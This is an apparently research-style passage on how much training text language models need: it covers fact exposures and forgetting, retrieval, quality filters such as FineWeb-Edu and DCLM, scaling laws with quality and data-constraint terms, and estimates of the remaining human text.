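Exposures to a fact are hard to count in natural text, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, and the wording varied from one biography to the next. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how much information they contained. For example, there were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each birth date contained log₂ 67,200, or about 16, bits. Each person's details came to 47.6 bits, excluding the name.

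After training on the facts about each person 1,000 times, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 times, they stored about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Another estimate of the maximum, cited in Li's preprint, is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

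These figures measure how much a model can store, so they don't mean that every fact needs 1,000 exposures. Models with spare capacity learned nearly all the details. A developer can therefore make up for less repetition with a larger model, since one with twice as many parameters can store the same facts after about a tenth of the exposures.

Filling a model to capacity takes over 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in compute-optimal training, even though the biographies contain little besides facts. The training settings imply about 80 tokens per biography, so 1,000 exposures to one person take 80,000 tokens, and at 2 bits per parameter that person's details occupy about 24 parameters. At 100 exposures, the model stores half as much and needs about 170 tokens per parameter. Doubling what a given model knows takes 20 times as much text, because there are twice as many facts and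 each needs ten times as many exposures.

### Exposures in ordinary text

In real training, a fact appears among billions of unrelated sentences. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, reproduced this by scattering passages about 2,048 invented facts through ordinary web text, with up to 1,000 exposures per fact in each language. On multiple-choice questions, their models scored near chance on facts that were not in their training text, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

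On such a curve, there is no single number of exposures at which a model goes from not knowing a fact to knowing it, which is why *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) proposes measuring recall as a function of encounters. The value of k depends on the accuracy the capability threshold requires and whether the model has to produce the answer or only pick it from a list.

The exposures also have to be in the language of the question. Gaber and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters on English and Arabic. When they tested it in one language, an exposure in the other was worth 0.9 percent of an exposure in the test language, so a thousand Arabic passages about a fact were worth about nine English ones on an English test. The highest value for ordinary training on two real languages was 5.9 percent, in a model with 7 billion parameters. Nothing carried over between two copies of English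 that used separate sets of tokens, so differences in grammar can't be the whole explanation. For a question in English, f should therefore count little besides English text.

### Gains and forgetting

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* that whether exposures to a fact add up depends on how far apart they are. The formula D = k / f assumes that they add up at any spacing. The researchers continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, on text mixed with passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, either in the same words or paraphrased. The researchers tracked the probability that the models assigned to the correct endings of sentences about each passage.

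The probability jumped after every exposure and then fell. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. But a model that had processed 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than it had after 170 billion. Training on more general text doesn't seem to make a model learn new facts faster, so a larger corpus helps mainly by supplying more exposures to more facts.

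Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. In the larger model, each tenfold increase in training since the last exposure removed between 14 and 26 percent of the original gain. If this trend continued, the gain would vanish after about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. (These figures assume that the paper's logarithms are base 10, which fits its other results.) Chang and colleagues conclude that if the interval between exposures is longer than a "learnability threshold", a model never learns the fact, however long it trains.

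The two facts in the worked example, which occur once every 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, are both frequent enough for this model to learn. A fact that occurs once in 10 trillion tokens is too rare, although the formula gives a finite number of tokens for it. The threshold also depends on the batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates. With batches a sixteenth as large, the threshold fell to between 1.7 and 8.7 billion tokens, which would make the rarer of the two facts too rare to learn.

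The exact threshold is doubtful. The researchers followed the models for less than 7 billion tokens after the last exposure, a tenth of the shortest threshold in the main experiment, and forgetting could level off later, before the gain is gone. They also measured probabilities without checking whether the models could produce the answers. Still, models do forget real facts. *LMEnt* (2025) traced facts through a model's pretraining and reports that the model learned some and forgot others throughout, learning the largest share in the last 20,000 steps.

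### Concentrating the wanted facts

A developer who wants a model to learn particular facts can raise f by choosing text that mentions them more often. If all mentions of a fact are in 1 percent of the corpus, training on only that part makes the fact 100 times as frequent. This reduces the number of tokens required in the worked example from 10¹¹ to 10⁹ at the low end and from 10¹³ to 10¹¹ at the high end.

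Switching from one general corpus to another does very little to make rare facts more frequent. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question in five collections, including Wikipedia and several large web corpora. The rank correlations between the counts were 0.87 to 0.97, so questions with few relevant documents in one collection generally had few in the others. The developer has to select text that contains the facts, or at least the kind of source that contains them, as filters that favour educational pages do.

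Concentration can reduce the text needed by even more than the formula suggests, because unrelated facts can interfere with learning. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about other invented people, most of whom appeared at most once. After 100 exposures, the model stored only a twentieth as much about the people in the original biographies as it did without the filler. Even after 1,000 exposures, and therefore 80 times as much text in total, it stored 1.3 times less than it had after 100 exposures without the filler. According to the formula, the filler should have increased the text needed by only a factor of 8.

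The harm depended heavily on the kind of filler. Text that kept repeating facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm. Ordinary web pages contain both common and rare facts, so their effect probably lies in between. Adding a marker to the start of each useful biography, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold, even with all the filler left in.

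If a fact appeared only in the text discarded to concentrate the corpus, f is zero, and no amount of further training on that corpus will teach it. The model also gets less training on kinds of language that the selection leaves out, such as casual conversation. And the selected text can run short. If a fact appears once in the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia in GPT-3's corpus, 100 exposures take 100 passes over Wikipedia, or 300 billion processed tokens, unless the developer has the passage rewritten many times.

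### Looking facts up

All these estimates assume that the model answers from memory. A model that can search a collection of documents doesn't need to store the fact, as long as the collection contains it and the model can find and understand the right passage. If a fact occurs at random once in a billion tokens, a collection of 3 billion tokens has a 95 percent chance of containing it. For a fact ten times rarer, the collection has to hold 30 billion tokens to give the same chance. These collections are about 33 and 333 times smaller than the 10¹¹ and 10¹³ training tokens in the worked example, and the model doesn't have to train on them.

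Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 20 billion parameters, the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer to each question. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on questions about rare facts. These became easier than questions about common facts, as they were for the human raters. Accuracy also improved at every frequency when a simple keyword search chose three paragraphs to supply instead, although the search was slightly less reliable for rare facts.

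If a model is allowed to search, it has to answer questions using reference text rather than recall the facts. The number of training tokens it needs then depends on how much text it takes to learn to search and read well, not on how rare the facts are. That can still be a lot of text. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, some comprehension scores were still improving at 30 billion words.

Search can't replace all of a model's stored knowledge, because the model has to know enough about a subject to identify what is missing and choose a sensible query. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease may not think to look it up, even when the symptoms fit. Understanding a passage also takes a lot of common knowledge, which would be impractical to search for at every sentence. But a model can learn common knowledge from little text, since a fact that occurs once in a million tokens appears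 1,000 times in a corpus of a billion. Retrieval therefore reduces the number of training tokens needed mostly by supplying rare facts, which account for the highest token estimates.

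## How the quality threshold changes the number

Quality filters remove the text in a corpus that seems to teach a model least. A stricter filter can reduce the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given test score, but it also leaves less text to train on. It eases a shortage of text only if the number of tokens needed falls faster than the number available.

### How developers build a filter

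Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, has documented its filters in unusual detail. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports how much text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl remained after each step. The figure for a cut-off score of 2 comes from *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later dataset built from FineWeb.

| Step | Tokens remaining |
|---|---|
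| Simple rules on web address, language and repetition | 36 trillion |
| Removal of near-copies within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules on layout and punctuation (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Educational classifier, cut-off score of 2 | 5.4 trillion |
| Educational classifier, cut-off score of 3 (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them. For any one of these numbers, the chance that two pages agree is s, the share of their runs that appear in both. The numbers form 14 groups of eight, and two pages count as copies if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one group. The probability of this is

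1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Two pages that share half of their runs have a 5 percent chance of counting as copies. The chance rises to 77 percent if they share three quarters and to over 99.9 percent if they share nine tenths.

Removing more copies did not produce better models. When the team removed copies across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on them did little better than one trained on text with the copies left in. In a snapshot from 2013, this procedure kept 31 billion tokens and discarded 460 billion. The kept text contained more advertisements and keyword lists, and a model trained on it did worse than one trained on the discarded text after copies within that text were removed. Good pages probably stay online for years and appear in many snapshots, so pages without copies are more likely to be junk. The team therefore removed copies only within each snapshot,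 and FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens still include many repeated pages.

Some of the later rules came from C4, the older web collection, such as those that drop pages containing placeholder text or curly brackets. The team left out C4's rule that every line must end with a punctuation mark, because that rule alone removed about 30 percent of the tokens. To find new rules, they compared over 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same snapshot, then tested 16 possible rules by training models on the filtered text. They kept three, one of which drops a page if no more than 12 percent of its lines end with punctuation. Together, the three rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1 percent.

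To build the classifier, the team used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions emphasised primary and middle school knowledge so that highly technical pages would not get all the top scores. Running Llama on trillions of tokens would take too much computing, so the team trained a much smaller model to imitate its scores. Scoring all of FineWeb then took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, roughly what it takes to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens.

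The small classifier's ratings only approximately match the large model's. At a cut-off of 3, its F1 score was 82 percent. This score combines the share of selected pages that are suitable with the share of suitable pages that the classifier finds. The team chose this cut-off because it best balanced performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning with performance on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model chooses how an everyday scene continues.

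### Comparisons that change only the text

To measure the classifier's effect, Penedo and colleagues trained identical models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, so the classifier cut the number of tokens needed for a score of about 33 percent by a factor of about nine.

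The saving is less impressive given how much text the classifier removed. FineWeb-Edu makes up 8.7 percent of FineWeb, so a random 350 billion tokens of FineWeb contain about 30 billion that the classifier would have kept. The two models therefore reached the same score after similar amounts of educational text, about 30 and 38 billion tokens. The other 320 billion tokens seem to have added almost nothing to the FineWeb model's MMLU score. The saving could be different at higher scores, since random guessing already gives 25 percent.

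*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), often called DCLM, turned such comparisons into a competition. Entrants select text from a pool of up to 15.7 trillion tokens, a random sample of a 240-trillion-token corpus from Common Crawl. They then train a model with fixed code and settings and run it on 53 tests. In the organisers' experiments with 7 billion parameters and 280 billion training tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 35 to 44 percent depending on the details of the classifier that selected the text. The best classifier looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its examples of good text were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. Human ratings of quality were of little help in finding good training text.

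The organisers used this classifier to build DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the full corpus. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this dataset scored 64 percent on MMLU after 2.6 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent after 15 trillion, nearly six times as many, and the two models did about equally well on average over the 53 tests. Another model of 7 billion parameters beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU after 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. It used a seventh of the computation, so Meta must have used about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2. Neither comparison isolates the filter's effect, because Meta's models also differ in design and training settings.

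*Nemotron-CC* compares the datasets under equal conditions, using the set-up described earlier. Every model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so the results show how scores differ but not how many tokens a filter saves. The table gives percentage accuracy for the two FineWeb-Edu cut-offs and DCLM-Baseline.

| Test | FineWeb-Edu, cut-off 2 | FineWeb-Edu, cut-off 3 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.9 | 53.4 |
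| ARC-Easy | 71.9 | 73.6 | 74.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.7 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.5 | 30.0 | 44.1 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 36.8 | 38.0 | 36.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 75.4 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 79.5 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.0 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 45.2 | 43.5 | 45.6 |
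| Average | 53.2 | 53.2 | 57.0 |

Raising the cut-off from 2 to 3 improved six scores, lowered four and left the average unchanged. The four tests with lower scores mostly concern everyday situations, which educational pages seldom describe. Repetition may also have lowered the stricter dataset's scores. The dataset contains only about 200 billion unique tokens, and the model processed 730 billion tokens from it, or nearly four passes on average.

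Penedo and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their FineWeb-Edu model was better than their FineWeb model at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse at predicting general web pages, Reddit and Twitter. The stricter filter may therefore increase the number of tokens needed for casual conversation.

Classifiers also differ in which pages they rate as good. In one Common Crawl snapshot, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both chose only 10 percent of the pages that at least one of them rated as high-quality. *Nemotron-CC*, from the chip company NVIDIA, therefore combined the DCLM classifier with two of its own and used the highest of the three scores for each page. In a sample of 13 snapshots, this selected 25 percent of the text, compared with 8 percent for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 11 percent for DCLM's. Models trained on the larger selection averaged 59.4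 percent on the ten tests, slightly above the 59.0 and 58.4 percent for the smaller ones. The stricter filters evidently discarded a lot of equally useful text.

Simple filtering rules can also discard useful text. The rules NVIDIA's team had been using removed 18 percent of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. Exempting those pages from the rules raised MMLU from 54.1 to 57.5 percent, while the average on the other tests fell from 60.9 to 60.6.

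Later developers still use a classifier with a cut-off. The training text for *EngGPT2* (2026) includes educational pages from FineWeb-Edu snapshots dated 2021 to 2025. It also includes FineMath, whose classifier scores pages from 0 to 5 for clear reasoning and step-by-step solutions. GneissWeb uses FineWeb as its starting point because FineWeb was large and had outperformed older public datasets such as C4 and the Pile.

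### A scaling law with a term for quality

The Chinchilla law treats every token as equally useful. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ).

Q is the quality of the text on a scale from just above 0 to 1, and γ determines how strongly quality affects the loss. If Q is 1, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

The researchers controlled quality by damaging clean text. For language modelling, they took passages from C4 and replaced half of the tokens in some of them with random ones. Q is the share of passages they left alone, so at a Q of 0.5 about a quarter of all tokens were wrong. They trained a small model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of quality between 0.5 and 1, with three runs for each combination. They repeated the experiment for English-to-German translation, replacing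 half of the tokens in each damaged passage with blanks instead of random tokens.

To keep the loss the same when quality falls from Q₁ to Q₂, D^β × Q^γ must stay the same, so the number of tokens has to change by

D₂/D₁ = (Q₁/Q₂)^(γ/β).

| Task | β | γ | γ/β | Tokens needed if Q is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, tested on C4 | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 2.02 times as many |
| The same models, tested on unseen data | 0.391 | 0.337 | 0.86 | 1.82 times as many |
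| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 1.62 times as many |

Suppose a model needs 1 trillion tokens at a quality of 0.9. Using the language-modelling exponents, we can estimate that it would need (0.9/0.6)^1.01 ≈ 1.51 times as many at a quality of 0.6, or about 1.51 trillion tokens.

In Subramanyam and colleagues' fit for language modelling, the equivalent amount of clean text is D × Q^(γ/β). Because γ/β is almost exactly 1, this nearly equals the number of tokens in the undamaged passages, so a damaged passage contributed almost nothing even though half of its tokens were correct. For language modelling, this contradicts their conclusion, based on the low values of γ, that models tolerate moderate damage well and that the effective amount of text falls more slowly than quality. In translation, damaged passages were still somewhat useful, perhaps because blanks remove information without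 adding anything false.

The losses listed in the paper also suggest that damaged text does more harm in longer training. At 10 billion tokens, lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 raised the loss by 0.087 nats, while the fitted law predicts 0.050. Judging by a curve through the three clean results, half-damaged text was equivalent to about half as much clean text at 100 million and 1 billion tokens, but only about a third as much at 10 billion. Three points are few for fitting a curve, but if this trend continues, the law's factor of two is too low for training on trillions of tokens.

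The law is hard to apply to filters because bad web pages are rarely random noise. FineWeb-Edu's ninefold reduction in tokens on MMLU would correspond to a Q of about 0.11 for FineWeb, far below the levels tested. That is close to the 8.7 percent of FineWeb's text that FineWeb-Edu keeps, as if the discarded pages were pure noise for MMLU. Some of those pages were useful on HellaSwag, so a single value of Q can't describe the corpus for both tests.

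### Why no single threshold is best

Suppose a model needs T tokens of unfiltered text to reach some score. A filter keeps a share k of the text and reduces the tokens needed by a factor of s. The developer then needs T/s filtered tokens, and getting them uses up

T/(s × k)

tokens of the original text. This is less than T only if s × k is greater than 1. A filter that keeps a tenth of the text therefore eases a shortage only if it reduces the tokens needed more than tenfold.

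By this measure, FineWeb-Edu slightly worsens a shortage. The classifier keeps 8.7 percent of the text, so the 38 billion tokens require about 440 billion tokens of FineWeb, compared with 350 billion without the classifier. These amounts are close enough that the small difference between the scores, 33.6 and 33 percent, could reverse the result. The gain in computation is much clearer, since the model processes a ninth as many tokens.

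Other methods of selecting data have produced much smaller savings. Villalobos and colleagues cite one experiment in which selection helped less than tripling the dataset and another in which it was worth about 20 percent more data. A 20 percent gain eases a shortage only if the filter keeps more than 83 percent of the text. Villalobos and colleagues don't expect selection to do much about a shortage, since its benefit is probably limited by how much of the text harms performance.

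When text is plentiful, developers can ignore k and choose the filter that gives the largest saving. In longer training runs, a strict filter runs out of fresh text. The table uses estimates from *Nemotron-CC* of how much different text each dataset contains after copies from different snapshots are removed. It limits repetition to four epochs, based on the finding that repeated text is almost as good as fresh text up to that point.

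| Dataset | Different tokens | Processed tokens in four passes | Passes needed for 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, cut-off 3 | 0.2 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 75 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.0 trillion | 4 trillion | 15 |
| FineWeb-Edu, cut-off 2 | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 |
| Nemotron-CC, without synthetic text | 4.4 trillion | 17.6 trillion | 3.4 |

Any of these datasets is large enough for a training run of 500 billion tokens. Only the most loosely filtered one can supply 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, in four passes or fewer. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from its own dataset. The model scored 70.3 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B after the same number of tokens.

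According to Subramanyam and colleagues, Goyal and others argue in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that the value of high-quality data depends on how much computation is available, because reusing a small clean dataset brings diminishing returns. The best quality threshold therefore falls as the training run gets longer. A developer who tests filters in short runs will tend to choose one that is too strict for a longer final run.

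The DCLM competition compares datasets only when text is plentiful. Li and colleagues report that dataset rankings in small runs closely matched those in larger ones, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. But at every scale, the pool contains about 57 times as many tokens as the model processes, so entrants can discard 98 percent of it without repeating any text. The rankings might not hold if text were scarce.

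Repetition doesn't immediately cancel out the benefit of better text, though. The NVIDIA team trained one model on ordinary Common Crawl text and another on a mixture in which the high-quality pages appeared eight times and everything else was reduced. After 1 trillion tokens each, the model with the repeated pages averaged 55.8 percent on the ten tests, compared with 52.5 percent for the other, although it did slightly worse on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and RACE.

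### How much human text passes the threshold

Estimates of the supply of text also depend on the quality threshold. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

For the high-quality stock, they counted text that had already passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, editing on Wikipedia or upvotes from readers. They estimated the amount of text in digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code. They assumed that these sources made up 30 to 50 percent of a good training corpus, and scaled up the total to cover the rest. Web text therefore counted only in proportion to the books, papers and code, even though there was far more of it.

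The 2024 estimate of the usable stock of public text is 300 trillion tokens. The table converts the 2022 figures from words to tokens at 0.8 words per token.

| What counts | Central estimate, tokens | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: text that reviewers, editors or readers have approved | 11 trillion | 6 to 21 trillion |
| 2022: text of any quality | 930 trillion | 86 trillion to 89,000 trillion |
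| 2024: usable public text, allowing for repeated passes | 300 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

In the 2022 estimates alone, changing the quality threshold changes the stock by a factor of more than 80.

The fivefold increase from admitting filtered web text explains only part of the rise from 2022 to 2024. Villalobos and colleagues also allowed for several passes over the text, which multiplied the stock again by two to five. Applied to their rounded 2022 figure of 10 trillion tokens, the two changes give 100 to 250 trillion. The 300 trillion figure therefore measures effective text, which includes repeated passes, rather than unique tokens.

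In their 2024 estimate, Villalobos and colleagues also set an explicit quality threshold, assuming that 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough for training. That leaves 51 to 204 trillion of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens, before any repetition. NVIDIA's combined classifiers selected 25 percent of their input, which is within the 10 to 40 percent range and would give about 130 trillion tokens. The share for FineWeb-Edu was 8.7 percent, just below the range, which would give 44 trillion. Both percentages are shares of text that had already been partly cleaned, so the shares of the whole web would be smaller.

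The new definition moved the expected date of exhaustion from about 2024 to 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. The old definition had already become hard to defend, because Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of all the high-quality text in the world. The forecast also depends on how developers train their models. If they train smaller models on more text, using five times as many tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal split, the expected date moves from 2028 to 2027.

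Counting private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half at the rate training corpora were growing. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, which could bring the total to 3 quadrillion when added to the upper estimate for the public web. They also think developers are unlikely to use most of this text, because doing so would seriously violate people's privacy, the text is probably worse than ordinary web pages, and competing companies control it.

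The quality threshold makes little difference to whether there is enough text for the most demanding capabilities. The worked example for the Direct Approach requires 2.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens, which is 77 times the estimated 2024 stock and 23 times the upper end of that estimate's interval. A few trillion well-chosen tokens are enough to train a model to answer exam questions as well as a current small model does, and for that capability the quality threshold mainly affects how many times the developer has to repeat them.

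### Whether the estimates are circular

If high-quality text is defined as text that raises a chosen test score, the number of high-quality tokens needed for that score partly reflects the definition. A developer could lower the number by repeatedly adjusting the filter, without making the text any better for other purposes.

The datasets described here are open to this objection. Penedo and colleagues used test scores to choose both their rules and their cut-off. NVIDIA's team sorted its pages into 20 groups by classifier score. For each group, it continued training a partly trained model on 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from that group, and then labelled the group by the model's average result on nine tests. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also selects school-level teaching material, and MMLU and ARC consist largely of questions on school and university subjects. FineWeb-Edu's ninefold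 saving may therefore show mainly how closely the selected pages resemble those tests.

One reply is that filters chosen for some tests also improve results on others. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline performed about as well as Llama 3 8B on average over 53 tests, covering areas such as mathematics, textbook knowledge and everyday reasoning, with less than a sixth of the computation. In a separate evaluation by NVIDIA, DCLM-Baseline beat the stricter FineWeb-Edu on seven of ten tests, including all four on which raising FineWeb-Edu's cut-off had lowered scores. A filter that only selected text resembling one test would be unlikely to do so well on such a wide range of them.

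This evidence is weaker than a true held-out test because DCLM's organisers judged datasets by average scores on their whole set of tests, which includes several of NVIDIA's, such as MMLU and HellaSwag. FineWeb-Edu's results on predicting different kinds of text are closer to a held-out test, because its developers chose the cut-off by test scores and not by how well a model predicted code or academic papers. Prediction improved on code and academic papers but not on Reddit or general web pages, so part of the gain is general and part depends on the subject.

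A narrower version of the objection is that filters might raise scores simply by selecting pages that contain the test questions. *Nemotron-CC* cites two findings from the DCLM experiments that make this unlikely. Removing pages that overlapped with MMLU raised the MMLU score, and FineWeb had more such overlap than DCLM's dataset but produced lower scores. FineMath's developers removed pages that shared a run of 13 tokens with MMLU, ARC or two mathematics tests. This check finds copied questions but not pages that teach the same material in the same style.

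Subramanyam and colleagues avoid the circularity because they set Q before training any model. Their factor of two measures the effect of random damage, but it is weak evidence about the difference between a textbook and a forum post. To estimate that difference for a capability such as conversation, researchers could choose the cut-off using one set of tests, then compare how many tokens of filtered and unfiltered text a model needs to reach the same score on a separate set of conversation tests.

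## Repeated, rewritten and generated text

When a strict filter leaves too little text for a long training run, a developer can train the model on the same text repeatedly, on rewritten versions of it, or on material that a program generates. These methods lower the number of unique tokens a capability requires, but they require more computation, usually because the model processes more tokens or is larger.

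### What a repeated token is worth

The four-epoch result mentioned earlier comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, in which Muennighoff and others trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also fitted a formula for longer repetition. If a corpus has U unique tokens and the model makes R further passes after the first, the training is worth as much as one pass over

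D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens. The constant R* determines how quickly repeats lose their value, and the researchers estimated it at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the corpus and sixteen passes 10.5 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times the corpus.

In their largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained on 178 billion tokens once. But most of the loss at that size is irreducible, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in the amount of training text. By the refitted Chinchilla law, the model would have reached the higher loss with about 150 billion fresh tokens, so the four passes were equivalent to one pass over a fresh corpus about 3.4 times as large.

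A model trained too many times on a small corpus starts to memorise particular passages and gets worse at predicting new ones, which is called overfitting. Some models in the study, including ones trained for 44 epochs, got worse partway through training. The researchers left this out of the formula because they expected that suitable regularisation could prevent it, so the formula never predicts that extra passes do harm.

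### A small corpus with unlimited computation

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. With ordinary settings, it got no lower than 3.75 nats. Too many epochs made a 300-million-parameter model worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each.

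The main remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and so makes memorising harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best setting was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models. With these settings, loss kept falling as the models grew.

The researchers lowered the loss further with ensembles, in which they averaged the predictions of several models. The models trained on the same text, but each had different random starting values and saw the passages in a different order. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the fitted curve predicted for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns somewhat different features of the text. Members of a large ensemble worked best when trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single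 model, so each overfitted a little more.

### Measuring data efficiency with an asymptote

If loss keeps falling as models grow, there is no best model to measure, so Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss at four model sizes and used its asymptote, the value it approaches as the parameter count goes to infinity. The asymptote was 3.43 nats for single models with strong weight decay. For ensembles, they extrapolated twice, first to infinitely many members and then to infinitely large members, and got 3.17 nats.

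To convert these losses into amounts of text, they also trained models with the ordinary settings on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted a curve of the form E + A/D^α to the best losses and looked up how much text the ordinary settings would need to match the new result. If L₁ is the ordinary loss at 200 million tokens and L₂ the improved one, the saving is

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α).

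Across training methods, the fitted values of E range from 1.89 to 1.96, and those of α from 0.23 to 0.24. With the middle values, reducing the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 nats gives a factor of (1.83/1.25)^(1/0.235), or about 5.1, compared with the published 5.17. Weight decay without ensembles gives a factor of 2.29.

The models that the researchers actually trained saved somewhat less text. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the ordinary settings would with 3.75 times as much text, and the best single model did as well as they would with 2.09 times as much. The 5.17-fold figure is still fairly credible for a corpus of 200 million tokens, because matching it with the ordinary settings would take about a billion tokens, which is within the range tested.

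The saving is much less certain to last for larger corpora. Kim and colleagues expect it to, because the curves for all the methods have similar exponents and asymptotes, which would keep the saving at a constant ratio. But each curve has three constants fitted to only four corpus sizes, and every point on the ensemble curve is a double extrapolation. With the middle values, the predicted losses at 2 trillion tokens are only 0.07 nats apart. The fitted values of E differ by as much, so these experiments can't show whether a fivefold saving would hold at that size.

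To get an ensemble's improvement in a single model, the researchers had eight models with 300 million parameters each generate text together, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The new model kept 83 percent of that improvement. When the text came from only one model of that size, the student trained on the mixture still did better than its teacher and roughly matched the loss of 3.43 nats predicted for an infinitely large single model.

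### The saving on mathematics text

The same paper reports a 17.5-fold saving from a very different experiment. Meta had trained Llama 3.2 3B on about 9 trillion tokens, and the researchers trained it on 4 billion more from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web text. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Training after the original Llama model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
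| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, usual settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| The same, with several epochs | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, usual settings | 39.2% |

Strong weight decay did not help here. Smaller batches alone closed nearly half the gap between the two runs with the usual settings, and they might have improved the 73-billion-token run too. The comparison is therefore partly between a tuned method and an untuned one. The saving also applies only to the extra mathematics text, because the model had already learned language and some mathematics from the 9 trillion tokens.

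### Scaling laws for a fixed corpus

Two groups proposed new laws for this situation in the summer of 2026. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. They tuned the weight decay and the number of epochs for each combination. Under the Chinchilla law, going from 100 to 400 million tokens should lower the loss equally for models of every size, but in their runs larger models gained more. Their SoftQ law therefore combines size and text before raising the result to a power:

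L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

Here U is the number of unique tokens, and ρ determines how abruptly the main limit shifts from too few parameters to too little text. The researchers fitted both laws without the 400-million-token runs, then used them to predict those runs. The typical error was 0.006 nats for SoftQ and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' results better. These findings weaken the case for Patel's tenfold limit, which depends on adding the two terms as the Chinchilla law does.

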